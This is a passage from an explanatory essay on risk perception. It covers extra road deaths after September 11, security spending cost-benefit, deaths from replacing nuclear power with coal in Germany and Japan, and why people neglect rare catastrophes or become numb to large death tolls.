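The estimates differ because researchers agree on how many people died on the roads in late 2001 but disagree on how many would have died without the attacks. Gigerenzer based his expected number on the average of the previous five years. The reanalysis instead projected forward the change in deaths between the first eight months of 2000 and the same months of 2001. This made the expected number about 665 lower and the estimate nearly three times as high. Americans have around 9,000 fatal crashes in an ordinary three months, so changing the baseline by about 7% is enough to triple the estimate. Blalock and colleagues allowed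 for time trends, weather and road conditions, and their monthly figure is close to that of the reanalysis.

Su and colleagues (2009) doubted that there was a national increase. Ayton, Murray and Hampton explain in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (2019) that Gigerenzer had not tested whether his differences were larger than chance would produce. Su and colleagues did, and found no significant national rise in either driving or road deaths. They also noted that American driving had grown by an average of 2.91% a year since 1970, so growth of 2.9% in late 2001 was ordinary, which would make the 0.9% from earlier in the year the unusual figure. However, their test of driving compared only nine data points and had about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in their data.

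### Who was driving, and why

A more basic objection is that national totals cannot show who switched from flying to driving. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents: An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?* argues that Gigerenzer risked an ecological fallacy, the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from group figures. If a million people had canceled their flights and stayed home while a million others drove to see their families, the totals would look the same as if the first million had driven.

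Details of the accidents support this objection. In the study that estimated 1,018 extra deaths, most of them occurred on local roads, and a disproportionate share were pedestrians and cyclists. A family driving from New York to Chicago instead of flying would have spent most of the trip on interstates. Su and colleagues proposed that stress was making people drive worse. They found that deaths rose only in the Northeast, where citations for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs also rose. Research in Israel also supports the objection. According to Discover magazine, two researchers found that traffic deaths there rose by 69% three days after attacks that killed more than ten people.

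Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in 2012 with figures for each state and Washington, D.C., which Ayton and colleagues summarize. In the last three months of 2001, monthly driving rose by an average of 27.2 miles per inhabitant from a year earlier, compared with a usual rise of 9.9 miles. Driving rose a little more in states near New York, where people had shown the most stress, but the increase depended much more on a state's highway miles or registered cars per inhabitant. Road deaths rose most where driving rose most, and not particularly near New York.

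This is better evidence than the national totals, because a purely national cause would not produce that pattern across states. But state data still describe groups rather than individuals, and the correlation between extra driving and extra deaths was only 0.42. The psychologist Jonathan Baron got a little closer to individuals when he found that fatal accidents increased more among out-of-state drivers, who are more likely to be making trips they could have flown.

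Both explanations are probably partly right. By Gigerenzer's count, fatal crashes rose by about 4% over the year, while driving grew only about two percentage points faster than it had before the attacks. If the extra miles were as dangerous as the average mile, they could account for about half of the extra crashes. Deaths per mile also rose in late 2001, by an average of 4.2% across the states, as one would expect if people were driving worse.

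Even the people who did switch from flying to driving may not have been neglecting probability, since some may have wanted to avoid the new security lines. Schneier's *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11* (2013) quotes an estimate that airport delays cause 500 or more extra road deaths a year by leading people to drive short distances they would otherwise have flown. Those deaths result from the government's response, whatever the passengers feel about terrorists.

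Others may have thought that more hijackings were coming. Rudy Giuliani, then mayor of New York, recalled that security experts expected dozens of similar attacks over several years, and a terrorist did try to blow up another airliner 14 weeks later. If a 300-mile flight is about as risky as 12 miles of driving, flying would have had to become 25 times as dangerous before driving was safer. It did not, but people who shared the experts' fears might have believed that it had. They would have been making Maria's mistake rather than David's. Nobody asked the travelers what they thought the odds were, so the road deaths are evidence of a harmful reaction to terrorism but don't show which mistake caused it.

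### Madrid and London

On March 11, 2004, bombs on four commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people. Spaniards took fewer trains for about two months, but road traffic and fatal road accidents also fell. Gigerenzer suggests that good public transport and long experience of terrorism may have helped people return to the trains. Spain also depended less on cars, with 586 registered per 1,000 people in 2004, compared with 808 in the United States in 2001.

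Ayton and colleagues studied London after July 7, 2005, when bombs on three underground trains and a bus killed 52 people. They used figures from other years to predict how many journeys and accidents there would have been without the attacks. Over the following nine months, people made 7.1% fewer underground journeys than predicted and 10.6% more bicycle journeys. In the second half of 2005, 214 more cyclists than predicted were injured or killed, an increase of 15.4%. Injuries and deaths among people in cars, which few commuters to central London use, did not show such an increase.

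Cycling in London had about 153 deaths per billion trips, compared with 9 for the underground. Fear was the only obvious cause of the switch, since the underground was running fully again by early August and had no new security lines. The increase in casualties is less certain, because casualties were already 35 above the prediction in the first half of the year, before the bombs. The three cases suggest that avoiding a dreaded form of transport does the most harm where the easiest alternative is dangerous.

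### Security budgets

The US government also reacted to the 2001 attacks, by spending more on security. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart (2011) put the extra cost of domestic security in the decade after the attacks at more than $1 trillion, including indirect costs such as airport delays. They accuse officials of several kinds of probability neglect. For example, the Department of Homeland Security often scored possible targets out of 80 for vulnerability and consequences and out of 20 for the likelihood of an attack, then added the two scores. A target that scored 80 and 0 would rank above one that scored 50 and 20, even though the first had no chance of being attacked. If the department had multiplied the scores, as an expected-harm calculation does, the first target would have scored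 zero.

Because nobody knows how many attacks there would be without the spending, Mueller and Stewart worked out how many there would have to be for it to pay for itself:

attacks needed per year = yearly cost ÷ (share of the risk removed × loss per attack)

They estimated that yearly spending had risen by $75 billion, and in *Slate* they assumed that the extra money removed 45% of the risk. If each attack would cause $100 million in losses, the extra spending would prevent enough losses to cover its cost only if there would otherwise be at least $75 billion ÷ (0.45 × $100 million), or 1,667 attacks a year, more than four a day. Mueller and Stewart (2014) repeated the calculation for attacks of different sizes in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*. The figures below assume that the extra spending removes half of the risk.

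| Type of attack | Assumed loss per attack | Attacks needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 shooting at Fort Hood, Texas | $100 million | 1,500 |
| 2013 Boston Marathon bombing | $500 million | 300 |
| 2005 London bombings | $5 billion | 30 |
| September 11, 2001 | $200 billion | 0.75 |
| Nuclear bomb at a major port | $1 trillion | 0.15 |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station, New York | $5 trillion | 0.03 |

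Giving deaths from terrorism more weight than other deaths would not change these results much. A study for the Department of Homeland Security suggested valuing a life lost to terrorism at twice the usual $6–7 million. The London bombings killed 52 people, so doubling the value of each life would add less than $400 million to the assumed loss of $5 billion. The number of attacks needed would fall only from 30 to 28. The assumed losses already include some of the wider damage, such as lost tourism and business.

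An obvious reply is that terrorists kill few Americans because the spending works, and this is a serious problem for simple comparisons of cost with deaths. The Cato Institute's *Countering Terrorism in the United States* (2017), for example, calculates that spending of $72 billion a year would have to prevent 4,800 deaths to justify its cost, and notes that Islamist extremists have killed about seven people a year in the United States since 2001. But those seven deaths happened despite the spending, so they don't show how many deaths it prevented.

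Mueller and Stewart avoid this mistake in their own calculation by considering how many attacks there would have been without any security. To judge whether the required numbers are plausible, they looked at 54 cases since 2001 in which Islamist terrorists planned or carried out violence in the United States. Most of the plotters had modest plans or were incapable of carrying out their larger ones. Officials sometimes hint at bigger plots they can't disclose, but when a *Washington Post* reporter asked for examples, even in general terms, she received none.

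These cases don't include people whom the security measures deterred from plotting at all, so the years before 2001 are a better guide. Mueller and Stewart credit the older measures and public vigilance with removing 45% of the risk, so if the country faced 300 Boston-sized attacks a year, about 165 would succeed without the extra spending. Nothing like that happened before 2001, when the government spent about $25 billion a year. The reply could still be right if far more people wanted to attack the country after 2001 than before.

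Past experience is little help in judging the risk of the largest attacks. Preventing a nuclear explosion in New York, or limiting its damage, could justify the whole increase in spending even if, without security, one would happen only about every 33 years. Mueller and Stewart think terrorists are very unlikely to manage it, but twelve years without one are too few to confirm that, and the statistics of very large attacks make any such estimate uncertain. Officials who worry about a nuclear bomb are therefore not necessarily neglecting probability. They would be if they used that threat to justify spending that does nothing to prevent it, and Mueller and Stewart say most of the money goes toward protecting against much smaller attacks.

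Sunstein adds that fear is a harm in its own right, so a government may be right to reduce even unjustified fear. If $10 million of visible security brought back $50 million of lost tourism, it would be worth buying even if it made nobody safer. Visible security could also increase fear, because people tend to worry more about an unlikely danger when they hear it discussed, even if most of what they hear is reassuring.

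Some security measures pass the test even if fear is not counted. Mueller and Stewart think stronger cockpit doors are worth their cost. They also calculate that if the $3 billion a year the FBI spends on counterterrorism removes 90% of the risk, the spending would pay for itself by preventing one attack on the scale of September 11 every 60 years or so.

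## Replacing one risk with another: nuclear power and coal pollution

Americans who drove to avoid flying after September 11 exchanged one danger for another. This is called risk substitution, in which avoiding one hazard raises people's exposure to whatever takes its place. Closing a nuclear power station removes a small chance of a reactor accident, but people keep using electricity, and the plants that then supply it have their own dangers. Nuclear power should therefore be compared with its replacement, because comparing it with no danger at all makes any closure look like a gain in safety.

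A simple formula gives the effect on deaths:

extra deaths = lost nuclear output × (death rate of the replacement − death rate of nuclear power)

Output is given in terawatt-hours (TWh). One TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours, about as much electricity as 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year. If a reactor that supplied 1 TWh a year closes and coal plants replace it, about 25 more people die each year at the rates below. The number of deaths hardly changes if wind turbines replace it instead.

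### Deaths per unit of electricity

The rates come from Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?*, whose safety data was last updated in 2022. They cover accidents and air pollution but not climate change.

| Source | Deaths per TWh |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | 18 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The fossil-fuel rates are older than the rest. Markandya and Wilkinson (2007), in *Electricity generation and health*, calculated them from European studies covering each fuel from mining to waste disposal, and Our World in Data (2026) still used them in May 2026. Almost all of coal's 24.6 deaths come from air pollution, and about 0.1 come from accidents.

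Death certificates don't list coal plants as a cause of death, so researchers estimate premature deaths from how much pollution a plant emits, where the wind carries it, how many people breathe it and how far it raises their risk of dying. Many of these deaths are among people who were already ill. The estimates are very uncertain. *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (Kharecha and Hansen, 2013) gives a range for coal of about 7 to 114 deaths per TWh. Our World in Data suspects that the true world average for coal is four to nine times higher, because the European plants behind the estimate had strict pollution controls and later research has found air pollution more harmful than scientists thought in 2007.

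The nuclear rate is based mainly on two accidents, with an assumed 433 deaths from Chernobyl in 1986 and 2,314 from Fukushima in 2011. It is the total number of deaths divided by the 96,876 TWh that the world's reactors produced between 1965 and 2021.

Our World in Data's *What was the death toll from Chernobyl and Fukushima?* breaks down both tolls. At Chernobyl, 30 workers and firefighters died in the explosion or within weeks. Another 19 who had survived acute radiation sickness died by 2006, mostly from causes unrelated to radiation. The remaining 384 are an upper estimate of eventual deaths from thyroid cancer among people who were children at the time, many of whom drank contaminated milk. At Fukushima, the Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation. The other 2,313 people died from the stress and disruption of the evacuation, which moved more than 160,000 people, some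 of them from hospitals and care homes. The evacuation also replaced one risk with another, although nobody knows how many people would have died if everyone had stayed.

The figure of 433 leaves out any cancers that low doses of radiation may have caused across Europe. Estimates that include them use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, however small. If a dose gives 1% of people a fatal cancer, then under this model a hundredth of that dose would give 0.01% of people a fatal cancer. If 100 million people each received the smaller dose, 10,000 would die, too few to detect among the millions who die of cancer anyway. The United Nations committee on radiation has found no persuasive evidence of such deaths after Chernobyl. The European Environment Agency describes the evidence on health effects as contradictory.

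The highest estimates make nuclear power look much worse, but still far safer than coal. In the table, the Fukushima toll stays at 2,314 and only the Chernobyl toll changes.

| Assumed deaths from Chernobyl | Origin of the estimate | Nuclear deaths per TWh | Coal's rate is higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 433 | Our World in Data | 0.03 | 870 |
| 4,000 | World Health Organization, 2005 | 0.07 | 380 |
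| 40,000 | Scientists for Global Responsibility | 0.44 | 56 |
| 60,000 | Highest estimate from the early 2000s | 0.64 | 38 |

The estimate of 40,000 comes from Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Reassessing the Chernobyl death toll*, which criticizes the lower figures. The bottom rows may be the fairest comparison, because the coal rate relies on a similar assumption. Nuc Eng's *The Risk of Coal Production*, a skeptical review of the coal figures, points out that the European project behind them assumed that even the lowest levels of air pollution do harm. Comparing 433 deaths with 24.6 per TWh therefore counts harm from tiny doses of soot but not from tiny doses of radiation. Even with 60,000 deaths from Chernobyl and the lowest coal rate in Kharecha and Hansen's range, coal is about 11 times as deadly as nuclear power.

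### How deadly coal plants have been in the United States

In *Mortality risk from United States coal electricity generation*, Henneman, Choirat and colleagues (2023) estimated that fine particles from coal-burning units caused 460,000 deaths between 1999 and 2020 among Americans aged 65 and over covered by Medicare, the public insurance program. They modeled how sulfur dioxide from 480 units traveled and turned into these particles, then compared people's exposure with Medicare death records.

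The total depends on how dangerous the particles are. Henneman and colleagues found that particles from coal carried about twice the risk of fine particles in general. When they used standard risk figures for fine particles in general, the total fell to between 200,000 and 240,000. Other ways of measuring exposure raised the total to as much as 790,000. They couldn't rule out that people in polluted areas died earlier for some other reason, but they found that death rates fell more where coal pollution fell more, which would be hard to explain if the pollution were harmless.

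Annual deaths from coal pollution averaged more than 43,000 up to 2007 and fell to 1,600 by 2020, as power companies closed plants or installed scrubbers, which remove sulfur dioxide from the smoke. Deaths from the Keystone plant in Pennsylvania fell from about 640 a year to 80 after the plant installed scrubbers. Coal's death rate therefore depends on the plant and the year, and a country that replaces nuclear power with coal can reduce the harm by cleaning up its coal plants.

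### Germany after Fukushima

In 2000 the German government negotiated a plan to close all the country's reactors by 2022. Angela Merkel's government later extended the life of the newest ones into the 2030s. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, about 250,000 people protested across Germany, and the government took eight older reactors offline almost at once. By May it had closed them permanently and restored the 2022 deadline for the rest. The last reactors closed in 2023.

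Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated the closures' effects from 2011 to 2017. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data about electricity demand, weather, fuel prices and power plants, then used it to predict how much each plant would produce in each hour with and without the closures. The difference between the two predictions is their estimate of the phase-out's effect. Simply comparing the years before and after 2011 would have been misleading because Germany was also building wind and solar power and fuel prices were changing.

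On average, Germany lost 53.2 TWh of nuclear electricity a year, 38% of what its reactors would otherwise have produced.

| Source of the replacement electricity | TWh a year | Share of the lost output |
|---|---|---|
| Hard coal | 28.5 | 54% |
| Net imports | 10.2 | 19% |
| Gas | 8.3 | 16% |
| Other sources, including lignite | 6.2 | 12% |

The last row is the remainder after subtracting the others. Lignite is a soft brown coal that pollutes even more than hard coal.

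Next, Jarvis and colleagues estimated the pollution from burning the extra fuel, using each plant's reported emissions. Power plants emitted about 12% more sulfur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and particles than they would have without the phase-out. Finally, they used published estimates of the health harm from large European coal plants' emissions to calculate that the added pollution caused more than 1,100 extra deaths a year. Hard coal accounted for roughly 80% of the harm.

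The death rates from 2007 lead to a similar estimate. At 24.6 deaths per TWh, hard coal accounts for about 700 deaths a year, and gas accounts for about 23. If the last row of the table is all lignite, which Markandya and Wilkinson put at 32.7 deaths per TWh, it adds another 200. The total is then about 930. Running fewer reactors avoids far fewer deaths. Even at the highest rate in the Chernobyl table, 53.2 TWh of nuclear power would cause about 34 deaths a year.

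Jarvis and colleagues also estimated the cost of the deaths using air-quality monitors near the plants. They got $4.3 billion a year, compared with $8.7 billion from the emissions data. At their value of $7.9 million per life, the lower figure equals about 540 deaths a year. This method counted only people living within 20 km of a plant, so it probably missed some of the harm.

They put the full cost of the phase-out at about $12 billion a year, including higher running costs and climate damage. In the published version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion, still mostly from air pollution deaths. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, explains that this version used data up to 2019 and found coal and imports still filling most of the gap left by nuclear power.

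### Japan, Tennessee and the slowdown after Chernobyl

Japan shut down all its nuclear stations after Fukushima. Power companies burned more fossil fuel instead, and electricity became more expensive. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) found in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* that people used less energy because of the higher prices, and that more of them died in very cold weather as a result. These deaths came from cold homes, so they would be in addition to any from air pollution.

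An earlier version, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), concluded that higher prices had killed more people than the accident had. But a research brief by Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020) says only that deaths from higher prices would probably exceed those from the accident within four years if the whole country responded like the places they studied. It counts 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. Japan has since raised the evacuation toll to 2,313. At the same pace, deaths from higher prices would take up to about seven years to exceed the higher figure. The abstract of the 2021 article omits the comparison. The government could also have prevented some of these deaths by helping poorer households pay for heating, so not all of them were an unavoidable result of closing reactors.

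An older case comes from the Tennessee Valley in the southeastern United States. American regulators became stricter after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and two nuclear stations in the valley, Browns Ferry and Sequoyah, shut down in 1985 for several years. Severnini (2015) used the shutdown to study babies' health in *Nuclear Shutdown, Coal Power Generation, and Infant Health*. Coal plants in the region replaced almost all of the lost electricity, according to a summary on climatechange.ie. Around the Paradise plant, which provided nearly a quarter of the extra coal power, the concentration of particles rose by 27% within 18 months. Eagle News' *Surge in coal pollution led to smaller newborns* quotes Severnini's estimate that average birth weight fell by about 134 grams, with the worst effects in the most polluted counties. The study measured health at birth rather than deaths.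 Its strength is that the extra pollution varied from plant to plant, so Severnini could compare places that relied on the same grid but had different levels of pollution.

The largest effect may have come from reactors that nobody built. Alexey Makarin, Nancy Qian and Shaoda Wang studied the slowdown in nuclear construction after Chernobyl. They found that construction ended in the United States, the country with the most nuclear plants, as Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) notes. An earlier version of their work, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, found that the worldwide slowdown came mainly from longer construction delays in democracies. It also found that more nuclear capacity meant fewer coal plants and less air pollution. Countries that weren't replacing their older, less safe reactors kept them running longer, so the reaction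 to Chernobyl may have made another accident more likely.

### Did dread cause the deaths?

These studies give good evidence that losing nuclear power can harm people's health, but weaker evidence that dread caused that loss, since governments and companies had other reasons to turn away from it. New reactors are expensive and often finished late, and they produce waste that stays dangerous for a very long time. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016) argues that the accident was only one of several factors holding the industry back.

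High construction costs can't explain why Germany closed reactors it had already built. Jarvis and colleagues estimate that these reactors cost about $10 per megawatt-hour to run, less than fossil-fuel plants, and nothing about their economics had changed in March 2011. Extending their lives would have required a one-time investment of perhaps $10 billion, roughly what the closures cost in one to three years. Japan's shutdown also followed directly from the accident. Cost is a much stronger objection to the research on Chernobyl, because plants that were still being planned could have been abandoned for financial reasons.

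Even then, cost and public opposition are hard to separate. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants, unlike coal plants, cost more to build in American states with stronger environmental politics, perhaps because opponents caused delays that raised costs. Makarin and colleagues found that the slowdown was greater in democracies with large fossil-fuel reserves, which suggests that the coal, oil and gas industries used the accident to hold back a competitor. If so, those industries' interests, as well as public fear, helped to stop the reactors.

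Some opponents had good reason to distrust the people in charge. The Soviet Union took at least three days to admit the Chernobyl accident, and did so only after sensors at a Swedish nuclear plant had picked up the radiation. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how the public came to associate the accidents with corruption, secrecy and decisions made by too few people. If a government has lied before, people have evidence for doubting its estimate of the chance of an accident, even if the estimate turns out to be right.

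Germany's history also affects how many deaths to attribute to Fukushima. Long before the accident, the country had made plans to close its reactors, partly because of a protest movement that began in the 1970s. The figure of 1,100 deaths a year is relative to a scenario in which the reactors kept running. If a later government would have cancelled Merkel's extension anyway, Fukushima only made some of those deaths happen sooner.

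#### What replaced the reactors

The death toll also depends heavily on what replaces nuclear power. Kharecha and Hansen estimated that nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths worldwide between 1971 and 2009, but they assumed that coal would have replaced about 95% of it. For 2010 to 2050, they estimated that nuclear power would prevent between 4.4 million and 7 million deaths if the alternative was coal, but only 420,000 to 680,000 if it was gas. WePlanet (2026), a group that campaigns for nuclear power, estimated that Germany's phase-out caused 24,000 deaths, assuming that coal replaced 98% of the lost electricity until 2023. Jarvis and colleagues found a much smaller share for coal, so WePlanet's estimate of deaths is probably too high.

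Their study deals with this objection better than the global estimates do, because they used data on actual plants to estimate what replaced the nuclear power. They also tested the assumption that the phase-out had led Germany to build more wind and solar power, adding 30 TWh a year of renewable electricity by 2020. This lowered their estimate of the total cost from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion a year.

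For new nuclear plants, renewable energy may be a more relevant alternative than coal. Germany's environment agency compared nuclear power with renewables and concluded that expanding renewables is the key to reaching net-zero emissions (Umweltbundesamt, 2026). A country that builds wind turbines instead of a new reactor gives up almost no safety. But a country that closes a working reactor while its coal plants are still running could instead keep the reactor and use the new turbines to replace coal.

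#### Accidents worse than any so far

Nuclear power's low death rate comes from a record with only two very large accidents, and a worse one could raise it. When China's Banqiao dam failed in 1975, about 171,000 people died, which raised hydropower's rate from 0.04 deaths per TWh to 1.3. If a reactor accident had killed as many, nuclear power's rate would be about 1.8, still lower than that of gas and less than a tenth of coal's. Accidents would have had to kill about 2.4 million people since 1965 to make nuclear power as deadly as coal.

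Deaths are only part of the harm from an accident. Aytbaev, Grigoriev and colleagues (2020) think people have overstated the direct threat to life from the three best-known nuclear accidents, but they emphasize the enormous disruption. After Chernobyl, 3,110 square kilometers were too contaminated to live in. Estimates of Fukushima's cost over 40 years range from $330 billion to $750 billion.

Jarvis and colleagues took these wider costs into account by asking how likely an accident would have to be for the phase-out to pay for itself. They assumed that it brought forward each reactor's closure by ten years, so that it affected the period from 2011 to 2032:

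cost of the phase-out = $12 billion × 21 years ≈ $250 billion

probability needed = $250 billion ÷ $750 billion ≈ 1 in 3

They compared this with an estimate that the world's reactors have a 50% chance of an accident as bad as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors, so its chance of such an accident over 21 years would be at most about 1%. At that probability, an accident would have to cost $25 trillion, or 33 times the highest estimate for Fukushima, to justify the phase-out. Even with the 2022 version's lowest figure for the cost of the phase-out, €3 billion a year, an accident would have to cost about nine times that estimate.

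A government could accept these figures and still prefer to close the reactors if it cared enough about avoiding the worst outcome. At 1,100 deaths a year, pollution from coal and gas would kill about 23,000 people over the 21 years. A 1% chance of an accident that kills 60,000 people means 600 expected deaths, so to justify closing the reactors, the government would have to give each accident death as much weight as almost 40 deaths from pollution.

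None of the studies settles the question of nuclear weapons. Kharecha and Hansen left out deaths that might follow if nuclear power helped more countries build them, because the uncertainty was too great for a meaningful estimate. This omission is a serious gap in any argument for building reactors worldwide. It matters less for Germany and Japan, which had decades of experience with nuclear technology before they closed their plants.

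A 2015 survey found that 81% of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out, but it could not show whether they were overestimating the danger of an accident or underestimating the danger of coal. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that both mistakes are likely. People can trace a nuclear accident to a particular reactor, but air pollution slightly raises the risk of death for millions of people, so no family can know that a particular power plant killed their relative.

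## The opposite error: ignoring catastrophes nobody has experienced

People have spent heavily to avoid hijackings and reactor accidents, but they also live on flood plains without insurance. A town threatened by hazard B, which has a 1% chance each year of killing 1,000 people, could easily ignore the danger in the same way.

Suppose the residents judge the danger only by the last 50 years. There is a 61% chance that B never struck in that time, in which case they would see no danger at all. There is about a 31% chance that it struck exactly once, in which case they would estimate the risk at one in 50, or 2% a year, twice the true figure. No 50-year record could produce an estimate of 1%. If many towns faced the same hazard, their estimates would average 1%, but most towns would underestimate the risk and the rest would overestimate it.

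### Learning a risk from a description or from experience

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) tested whether people treat a rare event differently depending on how they learn about it. The researchers asked 100 students at the Technion in Israel to choose between pairs of gambles. Half read a description of the odds. The others saw two buttons and had to discover the odds by clicking. Each click was free and showed one random result, such as 0 or −32. The students could click as often as they liked before choosing one button to play for real money, at two cents a point.

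There were six problems, and 25 students answered each version of each problem. The table shows how many chose the option with the rare outcome.

| Option with the rare outcome | Alternative | Rare outcome | Chose it after a description | Chose it after clicking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | Winning nothing | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 for certain | Losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
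| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 for certain | Losing nothing | 72% | 44% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 4 | 64% | 44% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | Winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 32 | 64% | 12% |

Students who had learned by clicking were at least twice as likely to risk a rare bad outcome, and less likely to try for a rare good one. All the differences were statistically significant except the one for the 20% chance of winning 4.

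The second row is the closest to a catastrophe. Losing 3 points for certain is like paying an insurance premium to avoid a rare, large loss, and taking the risk would have lost slightly more on average (3.2 points). Of the students who read the odds, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who clicked.

One reason was that the students made few clicks. The median was 15 per problem, or about seven per button, and 78% of the students saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. All 12 students who saw the loss of 32 less often than expected went on to risk it, but only 6 of the other 13 did. The students also relied more on what they had seen most recently. Results from the second half of their clicks predicted 75% of their choices, while those from the first half predicted 59%. A rare event has usually not happened recently, so this habit would lead people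 to neglect it even if they had seen it before.

Researchers disagree about how much of this is a psychological error. In *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Barron and Ursino (2013) report that Fox and Hadar suggest unrepresentative samples explain the result. If a student clicks seven times and sees only zeros, deciding that the button pays nothing is a reasonable conclusion from too little data. Barron and Ursino argue that such samples don't fully explain why people give rare events too little weight. If Fox and Hadar are right, a town could correct its mistake by studying the records of similar places, but the records may not be enough if people also discount what they haven't seen lately.

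The experiment is better evidence for the direction of the error than for its size, because its "rare" outcomes had chances of up to 20% and the largest possible loss was 64 cents.

*Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (Weber, 2006) uses vaccination to illustrate the same difference outside the laboratory. After the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, up to one child in 1,000 develops a high fever and about one in 14,000 has a seizure. Some parents read these figures and refuse the vaccine. Doctors know the figures but also remember thousands of vaccinations without serious side effects, so they tend to worry less. Weber acknowledges that doctors also have public health in mind, while parents are thinking of one child. The doctors' experience is also a much better guide than the town's, because several thousand vaccinations are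 a far larger sample than 50 years beside a single hazard.

### Why memorable disasters seem likely

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In 1973, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people whether R appears more often as the first letter of English words or as the third. Most people chose the first, because words that start with R are easier to think of, but R is more common as the third letter.

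People often judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall examples. This usually works well because common events are easier to remember, but it fails when something other than frequency affects recall. People overestimate the risk of hijackings after seeing them on the news, and they underestimate the risk of a disaster that has never happened because they have no examples to recall. Wiener (2016) calls this neglect the "unavailability heuristic" in *The tragedy of the uncommons*.

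The same habit should therefore lead people to worry too little about a hazard for years, then too much after it strikes. Weber similarly concludes from the research on experience that people worry too little about rare events on average, but too much when one occurs.

Weber used this idea to explain why, in 2006, the public was less worried about climate change than scientists were. Climate change is more gradual than hazard B, but in many regions few people had yet suffered noticeable harm from it. Some climate scientists had seen its effects in the Arctic or on Pacific islands, and scientists were also more used to relying on statistics. Weber expected public concern to grow as the damage became obvious, though perhaps too late to prevent it.

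Describing a future disaster vividly enough to frighten people is an obvious remedy, but it can make them worry less about other things. In one study, Argentine farmers rated their worries before and after receiving a forecast of bad weather. They became more worried about the climate and less worried about politics, although the political situation had not changed. A campaign against one neglected catastrophe could therefore make people neglect another.

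#### Insurance against disasters

Reading about a risk doesn't always lead people to exaggerate it. Weber points out that people on flood plains often seem to ignore the danger and fail to buy subsidized insurance. Suppose a flood has a 1% chance each year of destroying a $300,000 house. The expected loss is $3,000 a year, so a policy costing $2,000 a year would be a bargain. An owner who turns it down acts as though the chance were below 0.67%, unless they can't afford the premium or expect the government to pay for a new house.

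This is compatible with Kunreuther's finding that people would pay about the same premium against two very different small risks. People who barely distinguish between small probabilities can treat both risks as worth worrying about and pay far too much to insure against the smaller one, or treat both as zero and go without insurance they need. Weber suggests that the qualities psychologists use to map hazards, such as dread and unfamiliarity, may determine which mistake they make, but this is still a hypothesis.

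#### Why governments wait

Politicians have another reason to neglect a disaster that has never happened. Hazard B has only about a 4% chance of striking during a mayor's four-year term. A mayor who spends heavily on preventing it will probably leave office with no visible benefit from the spending, because the hazard probably wouldn't have struck during the term anyway.

Wiener contrasts this with the "tragedy of the commons", in which people exhaust a shared resource, such as a fishery, because each gains by taking more. Societies can learn from such failures and agree on limits, but they may have no chance to learn from a global catastrophe. Wiener considers this a better argument for acting in advance than uncertainty about the risk. Governments are uncertain about many chronic harms too, but they can tighten a pollution limit if people start to fall ill.

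Wiener also blames "underdeterrence", meaning that the threat of punishment or lawsuits is too weak to prevent the worst disasters. A company with $1 billion in assets can't pay for $100 billion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. But Wiener accepts that some precautions may not be worth taking, because a measure against one catastrophe could make another more likely.

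### When large numbers stop registering

People may neglect a catastrophe even when they know how many it would kill. Psychic numbing is the tendency for people's feelings to grow much more slowly than the number of victims. Slovic (2007) argues in *If I look at the mass I will never act* that this numbing helps explain why governments and the public have repeatedly failed to respond to genocide. In 1994, for example, killers in Rwanda murdered 800,000 people in 100 days while other countries did little. Slovic accepts that each case also involved political and military obstacles.

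The idea comes from research on the senses, which found that the perceived strength of a light or sound often follows the formula

perceived strength = (actual strength)ᵇ

where b is usually less than 1. If b is 0.5, as in some studies of brightness, a light has to be four times as strong to look twice as bright. If feelings about deaths followed the same rule, 1,000 deaths would seem only about 32 times as bad as one. Hazard A's 10 deaths a year would have a felt weight of about 3.2. Hazard B would have a felt weight of 1% of 32, or about 0.3, so it would seem only a tenth as bad as A even though the expected deaths are equal. The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, since brightness is a poor guide to grief.

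In 1997, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and two colleagues asked people how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. People seemed to care about the proportion saved as well as the number, so they valued saving 9,000 lives less when more people were at risk.

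Later evidence is mixed. *Numbing or sensitization?* (Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) repeated two of the 1997 experiments in five new studies with 4,799 people. One experiment showed numbing both times, but the other showed the opposite all three times, with people preferring to save a smaller proportion of a larger group.

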